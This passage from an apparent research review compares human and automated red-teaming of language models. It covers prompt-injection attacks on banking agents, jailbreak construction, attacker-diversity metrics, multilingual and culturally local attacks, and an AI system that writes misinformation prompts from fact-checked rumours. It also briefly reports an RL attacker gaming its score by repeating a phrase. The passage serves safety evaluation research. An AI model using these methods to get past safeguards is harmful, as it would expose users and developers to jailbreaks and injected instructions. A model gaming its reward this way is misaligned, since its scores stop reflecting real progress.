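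*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, had people and automated attackers work on the same kind of task at about the same time. It tested a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. Seven experts spent 144 hours attacking agents that did simulated banking, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model, with or without the defence. The cost was about $7 per strategy submitted and about $52 per strategy that worked. Anthropic's crowdworkers cost roughly $1.50 per attack in 2022.

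The researchers also ran two automated attackers. One used reinforcement learning to write short additions to an existing attack, and the other used an AI agent to propose and revise whole attacks. The table shows the share of banking tasks on which at least one attack worked without the defence.

| Target model | Human attacks only | Human and automated attacks pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
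| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |

At first sight, automation added nothing on three of the four models. But the automated attackers had never searched for weaknesses in GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. The researchers only replayed attacks developed against other models. On Haiku, people had already broken nearly every task, so there was almost nothing left to add. (Haiku's rate is also unusually high because the researchers had instructed it to act without asking for clarification. With its default instructions, no attack succeeded in the trials they report.)

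GPT-5.4 mini is the only informative case, and automated attackers broke many tasks there that people had missed. The pooled success rate is 36 points higher than the human rate. The human rate covers 42 tasks and the pooled rate is supposed to cover 45, but three extra tasks can't explain that difference. People could submit as many strategies as they had time for, while the AI agent wrote 225 attacks for each combination of model and delivery method, and only its best five advanced to the full test. Automation therefore contributed a lot with fairly few attacks, though the study can't show whether people or automation would have broken more tasks under equal conditions.

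Expert knowledge still helps when people and programs have the same materials. *AI Security Leaderboard* compares jailbreaks that experts built from a pool of known components with jailbreaks that a program assembled at random from the same pool. The experts' versions had a higher average success rate on every model. The experts concentrated on a few components that worked, while the random versions included many that did nothing or made the attack weaker. However, random assembly is a weak baseline, because an attacker model that learns from its results could also discover which components to leave out, as Capital One's system did with its tactics.

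### What a controlled comparison would need

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have held the target, budget and category of harm constant while varying only whether a person or a model attacked. Existing comparisons each hold some of these constant. Nasr's scenarios have the same targets and goals but unequal effort, and Li's requests have the same targets but different rules. Most recent comparisons involve agents taking unauthorised actions, so there is hardly any evidence about stereotypes, bad medical advice or other harms that depend on what the words mean to a reader.

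In a separate test, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same ten tasks and the same software, then plotted each attacker's successes against the number of tokens it had used. Readers can use these curves to compare the attackers at any number of tokens, not just by their final success rates. A similar graph could compare people with models by plotting successes against hours or dollars.

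Feffer and colleagues' experiment on instructions comes closest to a controlled design, though it had no human attackers. All five of their original sets of instructions came from exercises with people, so a study could give people and models the same instructions. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they included explicit definitions of harm, so giving examples to only one side could distort the result.

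A fair study would also need several people and several independent runs of the model, because a comparison of one expert with one run would mostly reflect which expert was chosen and how lucky the run was. With several of each, the study could report how well a typical person and a typical run did, and how success grew as more people or runs were added.

Distinguishing a true success rate of 75% from one of 69% with reasonable reliability takes far more than 29 scenarios. Each side would need around 870, or somewhat fewer if both attack the same ones. An expert who spent half an hour on each scenario would need 435 hours. At the hourly cost in Zhang and Baroian's study, that is about $60,000 per expert, which a large AI developer could easily afford but most university groups could not.

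## Variety and invention in human and model-written attacks

An attacker can vary a prompt's wording, meaning or strategy, and researchers call all three diversity. Suppose the goal is to get an assistant to urge its user to exercise every day. The smallest change is to the wording, such as asking for "a daily workout" instead of "daily exercise". The attacker can also change the meaning by asking about exercise for office workers instead of pensioners. A bigger change is to the strategy, such as planting the request in a web page instead of typing it to the assistant. That strategy was once new, and it exposed a weakness that rewording alone would not have found.

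Programs can measure the variety of wording and meaning fairly well. They are much worse at recognising a strategy that nobody has recorded.

### Measuring variety with ten prompts

Self-BLEU measures repeated wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU compares each prompt with all the others and averages the results, so a high score means little variety:

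Self-BLEU = (1/n) × Σ BLEU(pᵢ; all the other prompts)

Embedding distance measures how much prompts differ in meaning. A program turns each prompt into an embedding, calculates 1 minus the cosine similarity for each pair, and averages the results. The average is 0 if every prompt has the same embedding and about 1 if the prompts are unrelated.

The Vendi score estimates how many different prompts a set effectively contains. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), adapting a method that ecologists use to count species. It starts from a matrix of the similarities between all pairs of prompts. Dividing this matrix by n gives eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ that add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

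Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score runs from 1, when all prompts are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026).

The score can be worked out without matrix algebra when the prompts fall into groups of exact copies and the groups have nothing in common. The nonzero eigenvalues are then each group's share of the set. Two groups of five have eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5, an entropy of 0.693 and a score of exp(0.693) = 2.0. Nine copies of one prompt plus one unrelated prompt have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, an entropy of 0.325 and a score of about 1.4.

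| Ten prompts | Self-BLEU | Average embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Two groups of five copies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| Nine copies and one unrelated prompt | 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| Ten unrelated prompts | 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Of the two sets in the middle rows, the one with nine copies scores as more varied on Self-BLEU, because one of its prompts has no copy, but as much less varied on the other two measures. The choice of measure can therefore change which of two attackers looks more inventive.

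Suppose the tenth prompt is a new kind of attack. It may be worth more to a developer than everything else in the table, but it raises the Vendi score only from 1.0 to 1.4. In a larger set, one new prompt alongside 99 copies gives a score of only 1.06, and one alongside 999 copies gives 1.01. A question about gardening would raise the score just as much, because the calculation uses only similarity.

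*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes versions of the score that give rare items more or less weight. The version that gives them the most weight is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, so nine copies of a prompt plus one unrelated prompt score 2, the same as two equal groups. Under the version that gives them the least weight, the same ten prompts score 1.1. Giving rare items more weight helps a set's few unusual prompts count, but it would also raise the score for trivial differences in wording, because real prompts are seldom exact copies.

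### Training an attacker to be varied

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used all three kinds of measure to compare automated attackers. Their main target was a chatbot built on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the success rates are only of historical interest. An attacker trained mainly for success succeeded 88.5% of the time, with an average embedding distance of 0.03, which means it was writing almost the same prompt over and over. DiveR-CT's attacker only has to get answers above a set level of harm, and earns further reward for variety. It succeeded 86.9% of the time with an average distance of 0.38, so most of the gain in variety of meaning came with little loss of success. Lowering the required level of harm raised the distance only to 0.40 and cut the success rate to 48.5%.

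(The paper reports Self-BLEU the other way up, with higher values meaning more variety. Its Vendi scores are below 1, which the raw score can't be, so they must be on a different scale too.)

An earlier attacker was rewarded for the average distance between a new prompt and everything it had already written, so it could keep repeating a prompt and still earn a high reward. If a prompt is completely unlike the previous 1,000, an exact copy has a distance of 0 from the original but 1 from the other 1,000, for an average of 0.999. DiveR-CT closes this loophole by comparing each new prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbours.

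When the researchers went back to comparing with everything, the average distance rose from 0.39 to 0.41, while the three other measures of variety fell. The differences were small and came from three runs of each version, but they suggest that a team shouldn't judge an attacker's variety by the measure it trained the attacker to raise.

### Estimating what a generator has left

A team may also want to know whether its generator still has anything new to offer. The usual method dates from 1953, when the statistician I. J. Good published work he had done with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime code-breaking centre. (*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) tells this history and proposes a replacement for estimating whole distributions.) The team sorts the prompts into kinds, counts the kinds that have appeared exactly once, f₁, and divides by the number of prompts:

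chance that the next prompt is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

A generator that is still producing many one-offs probably has more to come.

Suppose a generator writes 100 prompts and 12 kinds appear exactly once, so the estimate is 12%. After 1,000 prompts, only ten kinds have appeared exactly once, and the estimate is 1%. This estimates how often the generator's next prompt would be a new kind, given the same instructions and settings. It doesn't show that the test covers 99% of attacks. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses the same statistic, describes it as an estimate of what "the samplers have not yet drawn". A strategy the generator never uses will never be among the kinds that appear once. Real attackers use a different range of strategies, and if 30% of their attacks use strategies outside the generator's range, the estimate can fall to zero while the test still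 misses all of those attacks.

To find out about that 30%, the team could take 200 attacks by outside testers, sort them into the same kinds, and count how many belong to a kind the generator has already produced. If 140 do, the generator covers about 70% of what such testers try. This calculation is as simple as the Good-Turing one and measures something more useful, but people, or at least a very different generator, must supply the 200 attacks.

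The estimate also depends on how a "kind" is defined. If a thousand prompts are all worded differently but use only five strategies, the estimate is 100% when each wording counts as a kind and close to zero when each strategy does. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* notes that a program that groups texts by syntax puts paraphrases in separate groups, which inflates the estimate.

The estimate can also be rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on its error that holds for any mix of kinds. For 1,000 prompts, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error is below about 16 percentage points, which is more than the fall from 12% to 1%. Typical errors are much smaller, but guaranteeing an error below one point would take about 257,000 prompts. The bound also assumes independent draws from a source that doesn't change, which is true of plain sampling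 but not of a search that builds on its earlier successes or a crowdworker who reuses a template.

Even a kind of attack that has appeared once may need more testing, since one failed attack is weak evidence of how the target will handle the next. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the estimate by counting as a gap anything seen fewer than a chosen number of times, instead of only what has never been seen.

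### How people come up with attacks

The most detailed account of human invention is *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). In December 2022 and January 2023, in the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models, mostly in their own time. They included research scientists, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

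Most of them did it for fun or out of curiosity, and worked by trial and error. One described falling into "a sort of a trance state" for an hour or two while trying variations. Another compared the work to alchemy, in which people mix things and see what happens without knowing why they work. They borrowed heavily from each other on Twitter and in group chats, where someone would post something odd and others would adopt it or build on it. One professional red team had started with an academic method for attacking older kinds of model, but for language models it went back to "square one" and did what people on Twitter were doing.

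Inie and colleagues identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* summarises these in five families: language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fiction and stratagems.

These accounts weaken the common objection that attacker models only recombine their training text. The interviewees also recombined and freely copied existing material, and a model can do both much faster. The interviewees drew on experience from outside computing as well. One had performed improvised comedy, and another knew of people who took ideas from religious services. But models' training text includes a good deal about theatre and religion, so this advantage may depend on whether anyone thinks to ask a model to use that material.

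Human testers' habit of changing goals halfway may be harder to automate. One interviewee tried to get a chatbot to write a fight between two fictional characters. It instead wrote a scene of them discussing their feelings and hugging, and he liked that better. The example is trivial, but a tester who changes goals like this can notice a failure nobody was looking for, which an attacker model with a fixed goal and a narrow judge would miss.

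The study can't show how inventive people are in general. Inie and colleagues looked for the most active people in online discussions and asked them to suggest others, so they mostly heard from people who had results to share. They chose not to count how many people used each technique. Most interviewees kept no orderly record of what they had tried, so it is hard to establish who invented what, or how many hours of failure came before each success. People paid by the task may also behave quite differently from people having fun.

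### What automated attackers have added

The most quoted evidence that automated search doesn't invent new attacks is a remark in an appendix by Nasr and colleagues, who compared an automated search with human contestants. The search tried many approaches without being told to, including unusual encodings, other languages, poems and fake system messages. But "at a glance", the researchers saw no completely new strategy that was missing from the literature and the internet.

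They are experts, so their impression is some evidence, but the search wasn't designed to produce original attacks. Attacks scored higher for getting closer to the attacker's goal, and the archive kept attacks of different lengths and degrees of diversity, but neither rewarded an unpublished idea. The standard is also very high, and the paper doesn't report applying it to the contestants' attacks, many of which might have failed it too.

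In the same experiments, the attacker adapted to MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares the results. Against one Llama model protected by MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked. When the researchers gave the attacker full details of the defence, it quickly found an approach tailored to the double run, and its success rate rose to 95%. Whether this counts as a new strategy depends partly on the definition, but the attacker at least solved an unfamiliar problem from a description of it.

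An attacker can also find inventive ways to raise its score that reveal almost nothing about the defence. In another of these tests, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning unexpectedly learned to repeat a phrase many times, because that made the target more likely to echo it, which raised the score.

In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the search for new strategies. One part of their system searches a database of research papers for attack methods, scores them for novelty and likely success, and writes code for the promising ones. It also combines principles from several papers into new proposals. An attack that succeeds less than 30% of the time in a first trial goes back for revision. Another part of the system then chooses attacks from the growing library and records which combinations worked.

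The researchers tested three versions of the library against a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 2024, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Attacks in the library | Attack success rate, by request |
|---|---|
| Human-derived and agent-proposed | 82% |
| Agent-proposed only | 78% |
| Human-derived only | 75% |

(The text of the paper gives 86% for the full library, and the table 82%.)

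The agent's attacks did better than the human ones by three points, or about seven requests out of 240, which could easily be chance. The labels are also misleading. The four "human" attacks include PAIR, in which a model rewrites the prompts, and the "agent-proposed" attacks include several published methods that the agent had only turned into code. The paper calls two of the agent's attacks novel, one using obscure cultural references and the other using puzzles. The one using cultural references succeeded on 48% of requests by itself, compared with 63% for the best human attack, a single jailbreak written by a well-known expert.

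The strongest combination the system found, at 83%, joined that expert's jailbreak to a published method. The agent invented neither part but found that they worked well together. Such recombination is useful to a tester, and a system that records every result can do it more thoroughly than a person working from saved screenshots. But it depends on a supply of existing attacks. AutoRedTeamer takes them from research papers, and other systems take tactics from logs of real users' chats. Either supply would shrink if people stopped inventing attacks.

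Zhou and colleagues also say that their system matches the diversity of AIR-Bench, a human-curated set of test prompts. They base this on a map of embeddings for successful prompts in three randomly chosen categories, where the system's prompts cover about as wide an area as those from AIR-Bench. This is evidence about variety of meaning, but prompts on a hundred subjects can cover a wide area of such a map even if they all use the same trick.

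Older automated attackers often repeated their tricks. In *SAGE-RT*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) criticise two of them, PAIR and TAP, for relying mostly on role play, fictional scenarios and direct questions. They instead gave a model nine types of attack and made it write all nine for every topic, which guarantees those nine types but excludes any others. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Enkrypt AI, and were presenting a competing method, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of others.

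### Extending human prompts with a model

A better-controlled comparison starts from prompts that people wrote for a public competition. Participants in *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) looked for innocent-sounding prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. They explained how each attack worked, and independent annotators checked the results.

*Lexically-constrained automated prompt augmentation* took two strategies from this collection and used an automated procedure to write similar prompts. The new prompts produced unsafe images about 72% as often as the human prompts did. A team that can produce several times as many prompts this way would still find more failures in total, but they would all come from two strategies that people had thought of.

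Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) expanded the same collection in *From Seed to Harvest*. They chose 1,000 human prompts and identified seven strategies in the participants' explanations. Four language models then rewrote each prompt using each strategy, and a program picked the most dissimilar results. This took about 12 hours of computing and produced 27,650 new prompts, slightly fewer than planned because the models refused some of the most sensitive requests.

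Three classifiers judged the images. The figures are the share of images each one flagged as unsafe.

| Classifier | Human prompts | Model-extended prompts |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, which detects nudity | 41% | 31% |
| Q16, which covers a broader range of harms | 18% | 12% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 15% | 36% |

Quaye and colleagues call the success rates comparable, but the extended prompts did worse on two classifiers and much better on the third, a safety filter. The filter looks for 17 concepts, nearly all of them sexual, yet it flagged slightly more images from prompts meant to reveal bias (41%) than from prompts meant to produce sexual content (40%). It may have been reacting to something other than the intended harm. None of the three classifiers is well suited to finding a stereotype, because each picture might look acceptable on its own. Given the human-written prompt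 "Friday Prayers", the generator drew only Muslims, although other faiths also hold services on Fridays.

Models used a clearly wider variety of place names than people did. The extended set contains 535 different place names, compared with 58 in the human prompts, and their entropy rose from 5.28 to 7.48 bits, equivalent to going from about 39 equally common places to about 179. Part of the increase in the number of places arose because the extended set has 28 times as many prompts and because one of the seven strategies was to swap one place for another. In a fairer comparison, using sets of equal size, 1,000 prompts that models had rewritten from human ones without any strategy contained 186 different place names, about three times as many as the human prompts.

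People's prompts were not especially varied either. Only 3,748 of the 6,105 prompts collected in the competition were distinct, though some of the repeats may be the same prompt submitted with several images. Sexual prompts outnumbered hateful ones by about eight to one.

However, people devised all seven strategies, and the procedure gave the models no way to add another. It therefore shows that models can apply human ideas to many more subjects, but does not show whether they could have come up with those ideas themselves.

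### Original work by models in 2026

Tests in computer security now suggest that models can invent attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite".

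A previously unknown flaw can still be of a familiar type, so finding one doesn't necessarily take a new strategy. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from a general goal. Before Astra's release, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both models had done original security research while breaking into its hardest simulated company network.

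This ability does not necessarily carry over to every kind of red-teaming. Inventing something useful involves producing unusual ideas and then recognising the good ones. Models can easily produce ideas in any field. In security, recognising a good one is often easy too, since a program can confirm that the attacker got in. A model can therefore try thousands of strange approaches and keep the one that works, even if nobody understands at first why it does. A search for conversations that slowly encourage someone's delusions, or for jokes that humiliate people from one region, can keep only what its judge recognises as harmful.

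An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation. When they replaced their original classifier with Llama Guard 2, which covers more kinds of harm, the DiveR-CT attacker began to find attacks related to cybersecurity that it had never produced. The attacker's method hadn't changed, so the old classifier had been limiting it. The classifier wasn't the only limit, because two other attackers used the new one and did not find these attacks. Cybersecurity was already on the new classifier's list, though, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a harm that isn't on any list.

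Recent models may well recognise unfamiliar harms better than older classifiers do. If so, part of this obstacle will disappear, but none of the studies above tests whether they do. A direct test would have people and current models attack the same target, trying to elicit a harm that depends on meaning, such as stereotyping. Experts who didn't know who had written each attack would judge the target's answers, sort the attacks by strategy, and compare the attacks with everything published before a fixed date.

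Real inventions are hard to sample because they are rare. If one attack in 1,000 uses a new strategy, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, experts would need to read about 3,000 attacks from each source, human and model, which would take roughly 50 hours per source at a minute per attack.

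## Language and local knowledge

Suppose a tester checks whether a chatbot gives tactless advice by asking it in English which flowers to bring as a thank-you gift. A translator can turn the question into perfect French, but someone who doesn't know that chrysanthemums signify death in France could read a French answer recommending them and see nothing wrong. A French tester would know to look for that mistake. The example comes from *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for ten countries.

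People with local knowledge can identify harms that translating known attacks would miss, because they know which groups people insult and how, what rumours are going round, and how the law and institutions work. Choi and colleagues also mention fraud involving *jeonse*, the large lump-sum deposit that many Korean tenants pay instead of monthly rent. A list of American frauds translated into Korean would not include it.

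Harmful content can differ between countries even when it is in the same language. Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Anecdoctoring*, sorted false claims that fact-checkers had investigated in India and the United States. The five people who appeared most often in the Indian claims were all different from the top five in the American ones, although both countries' data included claims in English. Within each country, the lists of the most frequently mentioned people overlapped strongly between the two languages in the data. English prompts written in the United States may therefore miss much of what people in India say in English.

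### Nigerian scenarios in Yoruba and Pidgin

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (October 2026), combined local scenarios with translated wording to test six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They adapted 172 prompts from four existing English test sets, for example by replacing generic references with Nigerian institutions and ethnic groups. Because these sets didn't adequately cover Nigerian scenarios, the researchers wrote another 228 prompts on matters such as political rumours on WhatsApp and the stereotypes that Nigerian groups hold about each other.

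All 400 prompts describe Nigerian scenarios but were first written in English. For the Yoruba version, a native-speaking linguist corrected drafts from Google Translate. Pidgin has no standard written form and mixes freely with English, so a native speaker translated those prompts without a machine draft. Yoruba has many proverbs with no direct English equivalent, and an insult that depends on one of them is unlikely to appear in prompts first written in English.

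Two native speakers per language read a sample of 2,160 answers, and a third person settled disagreements. The table shows the share of prompts that led to a harmful answer, averaged over the six models. Each figure comes from about 180 answers.

| Category | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural stereotypes and discrimination | 26% | 26% | 44% |
| Harmful instructions | 27% | 12% | 27% |
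| Hate and abusive language | 22% | 21% | 27% |
| Political manipulation and misinformation | 29% | 17% | 27% |

The clearest difference between English and Pidgin is in stereotype prompts, which the models refused 18% of the time in English but only 9% in Pidgin. In the other categories, the Pidgin success rates were within five percentage points of the English ones, a difference that could be chance. Anyanwu and colleagues suggest that safety filters are worse at detecting harm expressed in social or cultural terms than openly harmful requests.

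The six models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so current models may do much better. The study also doesn't report separate success rates for adapted and new prompts, so it can't show whether the new prompts exposed weaknesses that the adapted ones did not. Such a finding would be the best evidence for the value of local authors.

### When a model doesn't understand the attack

About 19% of the Yoruba prompts worked, compared with 26% in English and 31% in Pidgin. But the annotators judged that the models had understood only about 40% of the Yoruba prompts, compared with 78% of the English ones, so the lower success rate may not mean that the models were safer in Yoruba.

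A model that doesn't understand a request for dangerous instructions usually can't provide them. One of the Llama models sometimes just repeated the Yoruba prompt, and Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, repeated a greeting over and over. A judge that only checks for harm would record such an answer as a failed attack, just as it would a refusal.

| Model | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers in Yoruba | Refusals in Yoruba | Yoruba prompts understood |
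|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 55% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 1% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 0% | 8% |

Qwen gave harmful answers to only 1% of the Yoruba prompts, the lowest rate of any model, but this is no evidence that it is safe in Yoruba. It hardly ever refused, and it understood only about ten of the 120 prompts in its sample. In Pidgin, which it mostly understood, it gave harmful answers to 28% of the prompts, or roughly a third of those it understood. If it had also given harmful answers to a third of the Yoruba prompts it understood, the attack success rate would still have been only about 3%. If a developer improved Qwen's Yoruba without adding safety training, more attacks could well succeed.

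Gemini's low rate of harmful answers is much better evidence of safety, because the model understood nearly all the prompts and refused more than half. GPT-4o Mini understood most of the Yoruba prompts, but its refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and its rate of harmful answers more than doubled.

Comprehension is hard to measure too. The annotators scored GPT-4o Mini as understanding only 50% of the English prompts, which is implausible for a model that writes fluent English. It refused 47% of them, and a bare refusal gives little sign that the model understood the question. A model can also give a harmful answer without understanding the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but understood only 8%, possibly because repeating an abusive prompt can count as abuse.

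Choi and colleagues, who count irrelevant and incoherent answers separately from refusals, found the same problem in models built for particular countries. Among 27 such models, those with low attack success rates tended to give more of these answers, partly because an incoherent answer can't also count as a successful attack. Attacks succeeded only 8% of the time against CroissantLLM, a French model, but it scored close to chance on a test of general knowledge. The ten leading international models gave almost no incoherent answers. However, all ten languages in the study have a fair amount of training text, so the result doesn't show how well those models would understand Yoruba.

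Training a model on a region's languages doesn't necessarily make it safe in them. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) gave six models hateful remarks in the languages of Singapore. SeaLLM, a model tuned for Southeast Asian languages, replied hatefully to 15% of the Tamil remarks and 3% of the English ones.

### Collecting material from local people

The simplest way to get local knowledge is to ask the people who have it. Anyanwu and colleagues report that the Amplify Initiative collected 8,091 adversarial queries in seven languages, including Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin, from 155 experts in various fields, about 52 each. The project shows that local people can produce a fairly large collection, but it focused on gathering data rather than testing models, so it doesn't show how many failures the queries would reveal.

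*Going PLACES* (2026) describes participatory red-teaming in Nigeria and Ghana, where local people helped test image generators. According to Anyanwu and colleagues, the testing revealed harms that Western safety frameworks had not been designed to detect. A test based on one of those frameworks would presumably have passed the same images.

For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) asked people from seven Southeast Asian countries to choose topics that mattered locally. The participants chose 1,338 topics and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them in English and their own languages. The researchers set few limits on what people could write, so this part of the collection didn't depend on an existing list of harms.

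Local people don't always agree about what is harmful. In another part of the project, four annotators labelled each item, and they disagreed more about local subjects than about general ones. For example, they disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. The researchers added a third label, "sensitive", for items without a clear majority. A company that consults one person from each country would miss such disagreements.

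### Automated attacks in seven languages

Developers can't easily hire testers for every language a model speaks. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) describe an Amazon system that needs few people. It works as follows:

1. A small model reads five opening prompts that people wrote about one category of harm, and writes new ones in English.
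2. A translation program puts each opening prompt into the chosen language and sends it to the target.
3. The program translates the target's answer back into English, and the attacker model writes its next message in English.
4. The system repeats this for five turns, and a judge model reads the English version of the conversation.

The researchers tested six models from 2024. The success rate is the share of conversations with at least one unsafe answer.

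| Language | Average success rate after five turns |
|---|---|
| English | 41% |
| Spanish | 45% |
| French | 48% |
| German | 53% |
| Arabic | 59% |
| Hindi | 66% |
| Japanese | 71% |

These are large differences, and a company that tested only in English would have missed them. The system also makes it easy to add a language. But the attacker never writes in the added language, and the seven categories, such as self-injury and privacy, are general. The results show that familiar harms get past safety training more often in some languages than in others, but not which harms are particular to Japan.

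*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) overlooks this difference. It argues that automated attackers win within a fixed list of harms, and that the harms they miss are concentrated in non-English and non-Western settings. The first claim is reasonable, but the evidence cited for the second includes the Amazon study, which used the same list of harms in every language.

Machine translation seems good enough for general harms. Singhania and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same prompts into Italian, Arabic, Thai and Bengali. First-turn success rates differed by less than five percentage points. In Bengali, which has the least training text of the four, the machine translations did slightly worse.

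For *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), two native speakers translated 363 attack scenarios into Mexican Spanish and a third checked them. The paper gives two reasons for not using machine translation: translation programs tend to change the idiomatic language that many attacks depend on, and commercial ones may censor some categories of harm more than others. The translators did not adapt the scenarios to Mexican culture, so that only the language would differ.

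*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for people and a language model to share the work of translating Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Ordinary translation programs tend to soften insults or misread local slang, so language professionals prepared 20 translations in each language for the model to use as examples when translating the rest. Experts rated the model's Chinese and Malay translations within 0.2 points of human ones on a five-point scale.

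### Attacks built from local rumours

Anecdoctoring uses a model to turn local material into attacks. Cuevas and colleagues collected 9,815 fact-checks published between 2022 and 2024, in English and Spanish for the United States and in English and Hindi for India. They left out claims that the fact-checkers had found to be true.

A program first groups claims that are close in meaning and drops isolated ones. This produced 501 clusters, called narratives. One, for example, linked the deaths of various celebrities to the COVID-19 vaccine. Next, GPT-4o turns each cluster into a knowledge graph, which lists the people, places and groups involved and how the claims connect them. The graph leaves out the fact-checkers' verdicts because they might lead the attacker to ask for a correction instead of a falsehood. Finally, GPT-4o uses the graph to write a request for a misleading social media post.

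A judge model scored each request for harmfulness, and the system rewrote the weak ones. Then one of the researchers, who knew the language and the country, read every attack and picked out any that were incoherent or weren't misinformation. The table shows the share of the finished attacks that worked.

| Target model | US, English | US, Spanish | India, English | India, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
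| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 95.4% | 97.3% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.6% | 55.4% | 85.5% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.4% | 17.6% | 36.1% | 39.3% |

The local material helped most when the attacker had a whole narrative to work with. Averaged over the four target models, all from 2024, attacks based on a single claim succeeded 60% of the time, those based on all the claims in a cluster 68.5%, and those based on a graph 74%. The smallest Llama model, however, was most vulnerable to single claims.

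In the American tests, the models mostly refused requests about public health, along with some about foreign wars or public figures. In the Indian tests, they mostly refused requests about religious and ethnic conflict or prominent politicians.

GPT-4o also judged the answers, so the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts by hand, 100 from each country. Two people who knew the country read each set. Chance-corrected agreement between the two readers and GPT-4o was 0.962 for the American sample and 0.650 for the Indian one. One Indian reader agreed perfectly with GPT-4o, but the other was stricter about calling an answer a violation and often considered it neutral. When the researchers also counted neutral answers as successes, agreement rose to 0.985.

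Cuevas and colleagues take this as support for the judge. It does suggest that all three read the answers similarly and differed mainly in where they set the threshold. But the threshold determines the success rate, and two readers are too few to show whether the stricter one was unusual or whether many people in India would agree. If the stricter reader was right, the Indian success rates in the table are too high.

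The method depends on local people. Fact-checkers find the rumours and establish that they are false, the model uses them to write attacks, and someone who knows the place reviews the attacks. Fact-checking data exist for more than 70 countries, so the approach could be used widely, but it can't use a rumour that no fact-checker has investigated. It also wouldn't find harms that have nothing to do with false claims, such as slurs.

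### Do automated attackers miss cultural nuance?

Anyanwu and colleagues write that automated attackers still do worse than people on tests that require cultural and linguistic nuance, because the attackers lack the cultural norms and idioms needed to write realistic prompts. They cite a survey by Purpura and colleagues. But Purpura and colleagues say that people are good at noticing cultural subtleties when reviewing a target's answers, not when writing attacks, and they report no experiment on the subject. They also say that people outperform automated attackers, but in a passage about long conversations.

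The claim could still be true. To test it, native speakers and a model would each have to write prompts about the same local harms, and both sets would have to be tried on the same targets. No such comparison has turned up among papers from 2025 and 2026, including several from Singapore.

The closest evidence comes from the Amazon study, in which opening prompts by Mixtral, a 2023 model, led to more successful attacks than prompts by experienced red-teamers, though the human prompts were more varied. However, both sets were in English and covered general harms, and Mixtral had human prompts as examples.

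Some collections contain both human-written and model-written local material, but they don't allow a fair comparison. Chua and colleagues combine 293 model-written attacks in Singlish with 1,048 examples taken or adapted from local web forums. They kept the model's attacks because these had misled a safety classifier, so the attacks would naturally look harder than ordinary forum posts. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, safety classifiers did much better on prompts that local people wrote freely than on prompts made from templates. However, the two sets covered different tasks, and the template set had far more borderline cases, so the difference is not good evidence that templates produce better test prompts.

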